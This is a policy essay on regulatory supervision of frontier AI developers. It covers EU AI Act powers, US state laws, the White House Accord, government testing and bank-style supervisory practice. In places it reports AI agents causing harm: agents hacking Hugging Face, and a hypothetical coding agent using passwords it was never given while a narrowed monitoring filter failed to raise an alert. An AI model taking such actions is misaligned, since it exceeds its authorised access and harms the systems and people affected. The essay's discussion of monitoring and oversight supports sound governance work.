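# Cooperative supervision of frontier AI developers and the disclosure of adverse safety findings

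## What supervision is and who oversees AI developers now

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the best known in the United States. Governments have started to regulate them because their models can help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Some models also work as agents, which act on their own through software tools and sometimes do damage that nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links the hack to several new bills in Congress.

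Supervision is one way to regulate frontier AI developers. Officials monitor a company continuously, have broad rights to information about it, and use their judgment about how to respond to what they learn. Supervision is cooperative when officials rely largely on the company to volunteer what it knows and keep their harsher powers in reserve.

The argument for supervision starts from a gap in knowledge between developers and outsiders. A developer designs and monitors its own training runs and holds the logs of what its models did. It also runs much of the safety testing, so the same company is both a model's maker and its main assessor, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Outsiders mostly see what the company decides to publish. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern. Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that virtually all of them came to light after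 the fact, and that the companies' own accounts show their early-warning systems failed.

An adverse finding is a test result, incident or internal assessment that counts against a developer's safety claims or its plans to release a model. For example, a company announces that its next model will refuse to help with dangerous biology, but three weeks before launch an internal team gets the model to give a usable protocol. A formal filing is a document the developer must submit to an authority, such as a report to a state agency that an AI agent broke into someone else's network. The company may know about the biology result for weeks before any filing is due, and the result may not fit any category the law requires it to report.

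### Information and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills describes two elements of supervision, which he traces to the oversight of banks. First, supervisors have the power to gather information outside a formal investigation by reading internal documents and risk assessments, sitting in on meetings, interviewing employees at every level, and asking for more when something looks odd. Second, they have discretion to offer informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a launch, or move to formal enforcement.

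Each element is of little use without the other, because officials need information to choose a response and discretion to act on it. With both, a supervisor who learned of the biology result could ask for a second test, ask the company to delay the launch until a filter works, or conclude that existing safeguards already cover the problem. No one would need to have written a rule about that particular test in advance. Wills adds that discretion gives companies a reason to be open, since a forthcoming company can expect lighter oversight.

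Governments can also write fixed rules and punish breaches afterwards. Companies then know what they must do, which is an advantage over supervision, where Wills concedes it may not be obvious how to comply. But whoever writes the rules has to know beforehand which conduct is dangerous, and AI changes so fast that a rule may be out of date within a year or two.

Approval before release puts the burden on the company. As Sanger observes, drug makers cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a similar proposal for AI, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Under such a system, a company that would rather say nothing cannot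 bring its product to market. But approval requires an agreed standard of what is safe enough, and approval at release does not cover models used only inside the company. Models can reach dangerous capability thresholds in internal use before the public sees them, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI.

Under liability law, courts make a company pay for harm it has caused. No official has to understand the model in advance. But the injured party has to prove who caused the harm, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe. Wills thinks liability law would also struggle to address risks to society at large, such as help with weapons development.

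These categories overlap more in practice than on paper. Wills's scheme begins with a legal ban on training models above a set amount of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision, and it ends, in extreme cases, with the power to revoke a licence. Both are effectively forms of approval. He also counts aviation and drug safety among the industries that governments supervise, while Sanger uses the same two to illustrate approval. Supervision differs from approval in that officials keep learning between the big decisions. Wills bases his case on analogy with those older industries, and he lists ways supervision could go wrong, including arbitrary decisions, officials who grow too deferential to the companies, and government files that attract hackers.

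### Who can ask developers for what

By December 2026 developers faced binding law in the European Union and in some American states, and voluntary arrangements nearly everywhere else.

| Arrangement | Binding? | What authorities can get | Kind of relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes; duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Documents, answers, access to models for evaluation | Can be continuing, if the AI Office uses its powers that way |
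| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, once in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports; audits in Illinois | Mostly filings |
| White House Accord | No | Nothing on demand | Companies with their own auditors; some meetings with officials |
| US government testing | No | Early access to models | Repeated testing by agreement |
| UK government testing | No | Early access to models | Repeated testing by agreement |

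#### The European Union

The AI Act is the closest thing to supervision now in force. Since August 2025 every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these providers, could not enforce these requirements until 2 August 2026.

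Under Article 91, the Commission can send a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers that show whether the provider complies. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to fix a breach or reduce a risk, and in serious cases can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, those fines also apply to a provider that ignores a request, answers misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation.

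The AI Office first used Article 91 on 29 August, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. One set of requests covered safety and security, independent evaluations, and how providers monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training-data summary and, as Mondaq reports, had stayed out of informal compliance talks with the AI Office. This second set is roughly how a cooperative supervisor would use formal demands, sending them to companies that had not come forward voluntarily.

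By Wills's definition, the European powers are strong on discretion but narrower on information. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information sought and the deadline. A bank supervisor who can walk down the corridor and ask has a less formal and more useful power. The AI Office can interview people and inspect premises, but Mondaq describes those powers in connection with AI systems (finished products), not the underlying models. This distinction may matter less than it appears, because the AI Office also oversees products that a developer builds on its own model. Businesses that build on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89, and a well-documented complaint can prompt a request for information.

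#### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. These laws require developers to report critical incidents and to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and reduce severe risks across their models. Illinois also requires safety audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and newer California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors.

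These duties are binding, but under them companies and the state communicate mainly through documents. A company publishes its framework and reports when something has gone badly wrong. ARI mainly objects that the state laws require developers to have a framework but set no standard for whether it is adequate. An official who read a weak framework would have little basis under those laws for objecting to it. An adverse finding that falls short of a reportable incident, like the biology result above, could easily lead to no contact between the company and the state.

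#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. Kumari notes that the text does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. According to wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), turning the commitments into law "may make sense" as the technology evolves.

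The internal teams and the auditors report adverse findings to the board committee, which has to see that someone fixes the problem. The published commitments give no government office a right to see those reports, so a bad result could pass through all four layers as intended and never leave the company. Sanger writes that the companies also agreed to place outside experts inside their development process, with the power to raise the alarm. The wording that The Western Journal prints is much weaker and refers only to "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

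Officials met the signatories on 3 December and settled on deadlines for the Accord, according to the White House account reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. This is more follow-up than a signing ceremony usually gets, but officials still have no right to information, and a company that misses a deadline breaks its commitment without breaking the law.

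#### Government testing in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests some models before their public release, by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess the model's underlying capabilities. The agreements also cover testing after release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements and that CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

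An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary route for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*), and the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

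It is less clear whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this among the open questions in July. The administration finished the detailed framework by early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). ARI claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The order creates no such power. If ARI is right, officials are exercising discretion without a public standard, which is the arbitrariness that critics of supervision worry about.

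Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement and has no statutory right of access to them. Sanger calls it far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart, which he describes as a bit player in the current debates.

Testing of this kind can last for years and build expertise within government, but it does not entitle anyone to the developer's own findings. A two-week evaluation may well miss what an internal team found over three months.

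#### Bills before Congress

No federal statute gave American officials standing access to frontier developers at the start of December 2026. The leading proposal was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused would face civil or criminal penalties.

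The bill would be binding, and its regular outside reviews would come closer to a continuing supervisory relationship than the state laws do, though mostly with a private verifier. The government would have few intermediate powers and could use its strongest one only at a late stage. Even Fathom (2026), a supportive nonprofit that champions independent verification, asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, before catastrophe is imminent.

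*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only less strict state laws. Under the July approach, federal laws would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. If the bill does not pass before the Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers with a Republican in the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

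Rival drafts differ most on how much discretion officials should have. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under that bill, registered outside evaluators would review developers regularly, but the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. ARI's blueprint would give officials more discretion, with a standing team of government examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

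## How continuous supervision would work

Most proposals to supervise frontier AI developers borrow from bank supervision. Economists and officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have described the daily work of bank supervisors in enough detail to sketch an equivalent for AI.

### Wills's proposal

The legal ban in Wills's scheme would cover training above the computing threshold and could extend to other risky activities. A company that submitted to supervision would send officials regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. If a system or practice in a report worried officials, they could use their wider powers to find out more about it.

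Wills expects supervisors to begin gently, perhaps mainly by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay, modify or reverse a deployment. Under today's voluntary testing agreements, a developer can withdraw and keep training. The ban gives companies a reason to accept supervision, because a developer that withdrew would have to stop training.

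The law would need to define which companies it covers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, which only a handful of models on the market exceeded in July 2026. He concedes that this measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, and he would let officials designate companies that structure their operations to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers as companies rather than regulate particular models or uses. The two ideas could be combined by using a computing threshold to identify the companies and then letting supervisors look at everything relevant that those companies do.

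In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the academic article behind his post, Wills sets three conditions for using supervision at all:

- No other form of regulation can achieve the objective.
- The objective matters enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision is actually capable of achieving the objective.

Wills concludes that frontier AI qualifies, because no other approach can reduce the risks without losing the benefits of innovation. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. Officials can only reduce a risk they can recognise, and there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. He responds that supervision lets a government build expertise before committing to rigid rules. That is a good reason to start supervision, but the expertise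 may not develop in time.

### Continuous attention and dedicated teams

Supporters of Wills's approach have added two features from bank and nuclear oversight. Monitoring should be continuous, so that information reaches officials throughout the year and not only at a release or an annual audit. It should also be dedicated, with a team that follows one company long enough to learn how it works.

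The main argument for continuous monitoring is speed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for registering developers and requiring reports from them, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A release review would also come too late if the model had already spent months helping to build its successor. Predictable checks are easier to game, because a company that knows which tests count can prepare its model for those and neglect everything else.

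Dedicated teams help with complexity, because people who have followed a developer for two years know which executive can overrule the safety staff and which internal report tends to arrive late. Both sides also expect to deal with each other again next month, which discourages the company from hiding things and officials from making pointless demands.

Continuous supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents could be very damaging and there are few companies to supervise. The largest American banks meet both conditions. In 2015, eight bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) held nearly 60% of the assets in the US banking system (Federal Reserve, 2015). Few companies train the most capable AI models, too, although that could change as training gets cheaper.

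Continuous supervisors can do much of their work from outside the company. American nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants, where much of what matters is physical equipment. Less of what matters at a bank is physical, and the Federal Reserve has moved away from on-site supervision. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) reports that the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms spent roughly 90% of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, but only about 55% in 2014. Remote access to the firms' systems had improved, and the New York Fed wanted its staff to share information with each other and keep some distance from the firms.

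An AI supervisor could likewise read most logs, test results and memos remotely. Working on site makes it easier to ask casual questions, but a standing right to call anyone in the company achieves much the same. The main exception is close inspection of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Examiners should do that at the developer's offices, because a government copy would give thieves a second target.

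### The layers of monitoring

Bank supervisors layer occasional deep investigations on top of constant light monitoring. The boundaries between the layers are loose, and officials can skip a layer if a problem is serious. No AI supervisor works this way yet, so the AI details below are illustrative.

#### Routine data and reports

A Fed team can ask for any report the bank produces. In practice, it receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures and has access to internal reporting systems. Eisenbach and colleagues note that supervisors are particularly interested in reports written for senior managers and the board, since these show what the decision-makers knew.

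An AI supervisor would want figures on current and planned training runs, interim test results, security incidents, and the number of alerts from the systems that monitor the company's own agents. It would also want a list of the models in internal use and each one's permissions. Memos from the safety team to executives would probably be the most valuable.

Software can do some of this monitoring. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers, already scans trading data for signs of manipulation. But automated monitoring works best on standardised data, and it can become a political problem. Industry has fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a huge database of market activity, and conservative critics object to the personal data it collects, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of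 market surveillance tool*. An AI supervisor that collected users' conversations would face the same objection, so it should collect counts and anonymised samples instead where it can.

Bank supervision teams can't read everything they receive, so they look mainly for changes. A sudden jump in a model's hacking score, a postponed safety test, or a report that stops coming would each give an AI supervision team reason to raise the matter with the company.

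#### Regular meetings

At the New York Fed, the senior officer on each team meets the bank's chief executive and board members. Specialists meet their counterparts further down, such as finance staff, heads of business lines and internal auditors. Some meetings have an agenda and others are open-ended. Supervisors may ask how managers "get comfortable" with a decision. They often ask several people the same question because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

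At an AI developer, the senior supervisor would meet the chief executive and the board committee responsible for safety. Technical staff would meet the people who run training, testing and security. The team should also talk to the product managers, who know how firm a release date is. If the head of testing says that a bad result would stop a launch but the product manager has never heard of such a rule, the team should ask for documents.

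#### Unscheduled questions

The next step is to examine the information behind the summary. In a more intensive version of this, which bank supervisors call "enhanced continuous monitoring", they request special data, hold detailed meetings on one issue, and test a limited number of transactions. They often prefer it to a formal examination because it is faster and more flexible.

An AI supervisor might ask at short notice for a random sample of agent logs from last Tuesday, or for every draft of a safety assessment. Short notice gives the company less time to select flattering material. Chain-of-thought traces, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, could show how an agent came to take an unauthorised action. Developers have already given some outside evaluators access to these traces.

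The answer will often settle the matter. A deeper examination is worthwhile if the raw material contradicts the summary, if the company can't explain a result, or if the same weakness appears in several places.

#### Deep examinations

A formal bank examination begins with a letter that announces it and requests information. The examiners write down what they intend to find out, record their conclusions, present them to the bank in a meeting and then send a report. Some examinations compare a bank's practice with its own guidelines or an industry standard, while others gather information the supervisors lack.

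For AI, examiners could try to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result, using a version of the model with its safeguards removed. They could plant examples of bad behaviour in agent logs to see whether the developer's monitoring catches them. If they suspected that someone had tampered with the training data, they could inspect it. They would rarely need to see the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

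Examiners can also study one issue across several companies at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics faulted bank supervisors for examining firms in isolation and missing risks that built up between them. An AI supervisor could ask every developer how it decides which agents may use the internet. If four companies require approval from a security team and the fifth lets any engineer decide, the fifth will struggle to argue that requiring approval is impractical.

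#### Escalation

The Federal Reserve's mildest formal tool is a written notice, called a matter requiring attention, that requires a bank to fix a problem within a reasonable time. A more urgent version requires immediate action. The Federal Reserve can then escalate to confidential agreements, which can restrict what the bank does while it fixes the problem, and then to public orders and fines.

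Supervisors rarely go that far. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 ordinary notices and 160 urgent ones to the largest firms it oversaw, but entered into only about 20 confidential agreements and took about 20 formal actions. Notices therefore made up about 97% of the total. The figures suggest that most supervision consists of getting firms to fix problems without a public dispute, though they don't show whether the supervisors were too lenient.

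A supervisor of AI developers could use the same steps. It might give a developer a month to repair its monitoring. If the developer failed to act, the supervisor might restrict internal use of the model and, if the developer still did not act, order a delay to its release. A sufficiently dangerous finding would justify starting with one of the stricter steps.

The timing would have to change, however. Banks took an average of 1.4 years to resolve the ordinary notices they had closed by November 2014, and about half of all ordinary notices issued were still open then. An AI developer could release several models in that time. Its supervisor would do better to tie deadlines to events, for example by requiring a repair before the next training run starts or before an agent gets access to the internet.

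### Why supervisors start with risk management

At each layer, supervisors would look first at how the company finds and handles its own risks. They would ask who runs the safety tests, who can overrule the testers, and what happens after a bad result. The Federal Reserve supervises banks this way, leaving each bank responsible for managing its risks and checking that it has strong processes to do so.

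One reason is that a team of 20 can't repeat the work of a large company's safety staff, but it can find out whether that work is any good and whether executives listen to the staff. A bad process will also affect every model the company makes, including models with risks nobody has thought of yet. And if officials approved each test, the company could start to treat safety as the government's job.

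Besides reviewing a bank's processes, the Fed also judges whether the bank has enough capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and enough cash and other liquid assets to pay its bills. A bank with plenty of capital can survive a mistake by its risk managers. AI developers have no equivalent cushion, and supervisors have no agreed numerical limit on how much danger a model may pose.

The New York Fed also found after the crisis that its teams had focused too narrowly on controls. In a 2011 reorganisation it told them to learn how each firm made its money, because a firm's business strategy creates the risks that its controls have to manage. A team supervising an AI developer would similarly need to know about revenue targets and competitors' launch dates. A company with excellent testing rules may still be tempted to rush its own release after its main rival releases a better model.

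So the process-first approach is sensible, but an AI supervisor should probably test models itself earlier and more often than the comparison with banks suggests, because a well-organised company can still be wrong about what its model can do.

### A supervisory year

A hypothetical developer plans to train a new model, use it internally and release it within a year. All the details that follow are invented.

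**January.** The supervisory team lists the company's main risks. The new model may be good at hacking, internal agents have wide permissions, and the September release date leaves little time for testing. The team then writes a plan for the year that leaves some staff time free for surprises. As at the Fed, the team doesn't show the plan to the company.

During training, from February to April, the developer sends the supervisory team weekly figures on computing use and interim test scores. In March, the score on a hacking test jumps from 20% to 55%. The head of testing says the full cyber tests will now start early, but the product manager knows nothing about it. The team asks for the test schedule and finds that nobody has changed it. It sends the developer a written notice telling it to set, before training ends, a score at which full testing starts automatically.

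From May to July, about 400 engineers use the model internally as a coding agent. Monthly alerts from the monitoring system fall by half, and the team asks for 200 randomly chosen agent sessions to check whether the model's behavior has improved. In three of them, the agent used passwords that nobody had given it, and the monitoring system raised no alert. An engineer had narrowed the alert filter in May because it produced too many false alarms.

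The team now opens a four-week examination. It plants test cases in the logs, and the monitoring system misses most of them. The team also learns that any engineer can change the filter without telling the safety staff. This time it issues an urgent notice, which requires the company to restore the old filter and limit the agent's permissions until the company has a proper approval process.

**Release (August and September).** In August the company's own testers find that outsiders could still get working attack code from the model, despite its safeguards. The supervisors already know the model and the company's staff, so they can quickly move on to deciding what to do next. They could allow a release without the hacking features, ask for a delay, or order one. The company proposes a new filter and agrees to wait. Supervisors rerun the tests with the filter, and the model comes out two weeks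 late. The company reports incident figures daily for the first month.

**October to December.** The team checks whether the safeguards work with real users. It also joins a review, covering every supervised developer, of who can alter monitoring systems. In December it gives the company a rating, much as the Fed rates banks from 1 to 5, and begins planning the next year.

The narrowed filter in this story harmed nobody, so it might never have appeared in an incident report. A review limited to the released model could have missed it too. The team found it because someone wondered why a number had improved. But the story assumes that the company supplied honest figures and complete logs. Even with a dedicated team, supervisors depend on the company to collect and sort most of what they see.

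### How many people it would take

By one estimate, the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banks in 2014. The New York Fed's figures for that year cover a slightly different group, which includes foreign banks and insurers. Each of those firms had a dedicated team of 8 to 21 people, with an average of 12, plus about 9 specialists in particular risks.

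Assigning 15 to 20 supervisors to each of five frontier developers would take 75 to 100 people. If a 20-person AI team divided its time as the New York Fed's teams did, about 12 people would do routine monitoring and other everyday work. Three would work on reviews that cover several companies, three on formal examinations, and two on less formal investigations.

These figures are illustrative, and the true number could well be higher. The Fed's teams draw on analysts elsewhere in the organisation, and other agencies supervise parts of the same banks. An AI supervisor would also have to build its own tests, because it couldn't rely on decades of established practice.

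Pay would be a bigger problem than headcount. Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. Specialists made up about 45% of the New York Fed's combined teams, so a 100-person AI supervisor with the same mix would need about $45 million a year just to pay its specialists. That is little compared with what developers spend on computing, and fees on the companies could cover it, as they commonly do in finance. But civil-service pay scales don't go that high. Wills hopes that the chance to serve the public and make important decisions will attract some people for lower pay.

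### Who should do the supervising

#### A government agency

An agency would be closest to Wills's model, because public servants would hold both the information and the power to act on it. In the United States, the obvious starting point is CAISI, which already tests frontier models by agreement. Thomas would build the new authority around CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Commerce Department, but separate it from the standards institute that CAISI belongs to. A completely new agency would avoid old habits but might take years to set up.

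The Commerce Department traditionally promotes industry, which is an awkward background for a regulator. Political control is another concern. Thomas points out that since the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss even the leaders of formally independent agencies at will, so a supervisor's attitude could change with each election.

Officials are already intervening without such an agency. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A supervisor with a permanent team could have raised its concerns before release, and the companies would have known whom to ask about them.

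#### A financial regulator

New York gives its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, a role in overseeing frontier developers. This makes administrative sense because a financial regulator already knows how to run examinations, handle confidential files and follow up on broken promises. But the state's AI law is based on filings, and doesn't by itself create the kind of relationship that the department has with a bank.

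At the federal level, a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would reportedly have the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, oversee a new industry body for AI. Thomas notes that nobody has more experience overseeing such bodies, but that the SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The SEC would have to hire or borrow people who know how to examine models.

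#### A supervised industry body

FINRA writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for such a body a few days earlier. Under Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. The White House Accord did not create such a body.

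Thomas's design goes further than a 30-day review, which is closer to approval before release than to continuous supervision. Every frontier developer would have to join a supervisory body, whose staff would examine data selection, training, internal models and monitoring after release. A government agency would approve the body's rules and could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce one the agency had requested. The agency could also punish developers directly. A levy on computing providers would fund the supervision, so that no single developer controlled the budget.

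The appeal of a private body is mostly practical, since it can pay market salaries and write technical rules quickly. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedoms, but says it never has. He also thinks the members would want strict enforcement against each other, since each would like to see its rivals examined.

But industry funding creates a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to credit rating before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, and Thomas also proposes a majority of independent members. The Council warns that even public members can develop conflicts over time. It proposes paying for safety specifications entirely with money from outside the industry and letting the companies fund shared testing tools.

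Under Thomas's design, developers elect the industry members of the board, which settles disputes over enforcement. A company that contested an adverse safety finding could therefore end up explaining its weaknesses to people its competitors had chosen. Strict rules on who may hear a case would help, but some companies would probably still prefer to tell a government official. The body would also hold unreleased information from every leading developer, and the Council expects it to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

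Recent experience in finance is also mixed, and governments sometimes decide they need to hold the data themselves. An organisation overseen by FINRA runs the Consolidated Audit Trail, the market database mentioned above. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it. CNA reports that the SEC's chair promised more accountable governance and better control of costs.

### The private-governance alternative

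Some writers would avoid a central supervisor. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that law should create systems for making and applying rules, as well as the rules themselves. One of her examples is a regulatory market, in which the government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, and companies choose which regulator to use. Under another proposal, developers could choose to sign up with a government-authorised private body, and those that did would get protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models.

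The main argument for having several private regulators instead of one agency is that nobody yet knows the best way to check an AI system. One agency would tend to pick one method and apply it to everybody, so a mistake would affect the whole industry. Several private bodies could try different tests and technical standards, and compete on cost. They could also hire people faster than a government can, and a new president couldn't quickly replace all their leaders. Supporters recognise that private regulators might compete by being lenient, and want the government to withdraw authorisation from the bad ones.

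That safeguard works only if the government can tell which verifiers are bad. A verifier that finds few problems may have excellent clients or poor tests, and an official would need access to the developers' own results to know which. The government would therefore still need much of the expertise and information that private governance was supposed to make unnecessary. Protecting developers from lawsuits is also risky, because it would remove one source of pressure on them before anyone knew whether the private checks worked.

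Competition between verifiers also divides information among them. If five developers use three verifiers, perhaps no one will notice that all five have the same weakness in their monitoring. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, similarly argues from the history of finance that industry bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

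Private verifiers could still do much of the technical work under a public supervisor. They could develop competing tests and supply engineers whom a government couldn't afford to employ full time. The supervisor would need the right to see the verifiers' raw results, including those the developer disputes, and to question the developer directly. Without those rights, the supervisor might never learn of a bad finding.

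## Consultation before formal filings

Much of what a developer tells the AI Office under the EU AI Act is in formal filings. The developer notifies the AI Office that it is training a very large model, submits its safety framework, and later submits a model report, which sets out one model's risks and safeguards. In advance consultation, the developer and the regulator talk before a filing is due.

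These talks can settle what evidence the filing needs. The EU's rules use words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which competent people can interpret differently. For example, a developer might plan to test its model's knowledge of biology with multiple-choice questions. If officials would only accept an experiment in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help, the developer needs to know early, because such an experiment can take months to organise.

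Early talks also raise problems while the developer can still change the model. Before training, the developer can remove dangerous material from the data. After training, it can add filters, limit who gets access or teach the model to refuse some requests. A week before launch, its only realistic options may be to rush out a filter or postpone the launch.

For the developer, the main benefit of early consultation is avoiding trouble around the release date. The AI Act has no approval step, so the AI Office can't delay a launch by reviewing documents slowly. But the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale, and most companies would rather answer difficult questions before release than risk losing the product afterward.

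### What the Commission expects

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office "encourages close informal cooperation" with developers during training, especially for models with systemic risk, to help them comply and release on time. It also "expects" proactive reporting from providers of models with systemic risk. If the AI Office later opens formal proceedings, it expects the company to keep engaging, for example through structured dialogues.

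The text says reporting is expected but only encourages talks during training. A shorter European Commission page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, is firmer, stating that companies with new models "are expected to informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff. Neither page prescribes an agenda, a deadline for replies or a written record of the talks.

The 2025 guidelines also set out a transition period:

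- Companies whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain a model to repair past actions where that is impossible, but must disclose and justify such cases.
- Companies with newer models, including models still in training or at the planning stage, should tell the AI Office if they expect difficulties, and say how and when they will comply.
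- A company releasing its first model with systemic risk gets particular consideration, so that it can launch on time.
- The Commission will take into account that outside evaluation of models is still immature and its methods may be inconsistent.

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the Commission also promised leniency to companies that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. If they didn't carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them catch up, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code. A signatory could therefore admit in the spring of 2026 that its safety framework was incomplete, with little legal risk. Since 2 August 2026, the officials who give informal advice have worked for an authority that can also fine the companies they advise.

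Companies that don't sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. The Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and demands for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about what they are doing. This gives companies a practical reason to volunteer information, separate from any reduction in fines.

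### The filing deadlines

The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, currently 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training. The European Commission says developers should estimate the amount of training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to book the computing power in advance. The notification can therefore be due before the model exists. It contains the estimate and the method behind it, but does not include an assessment of the model's dangers.

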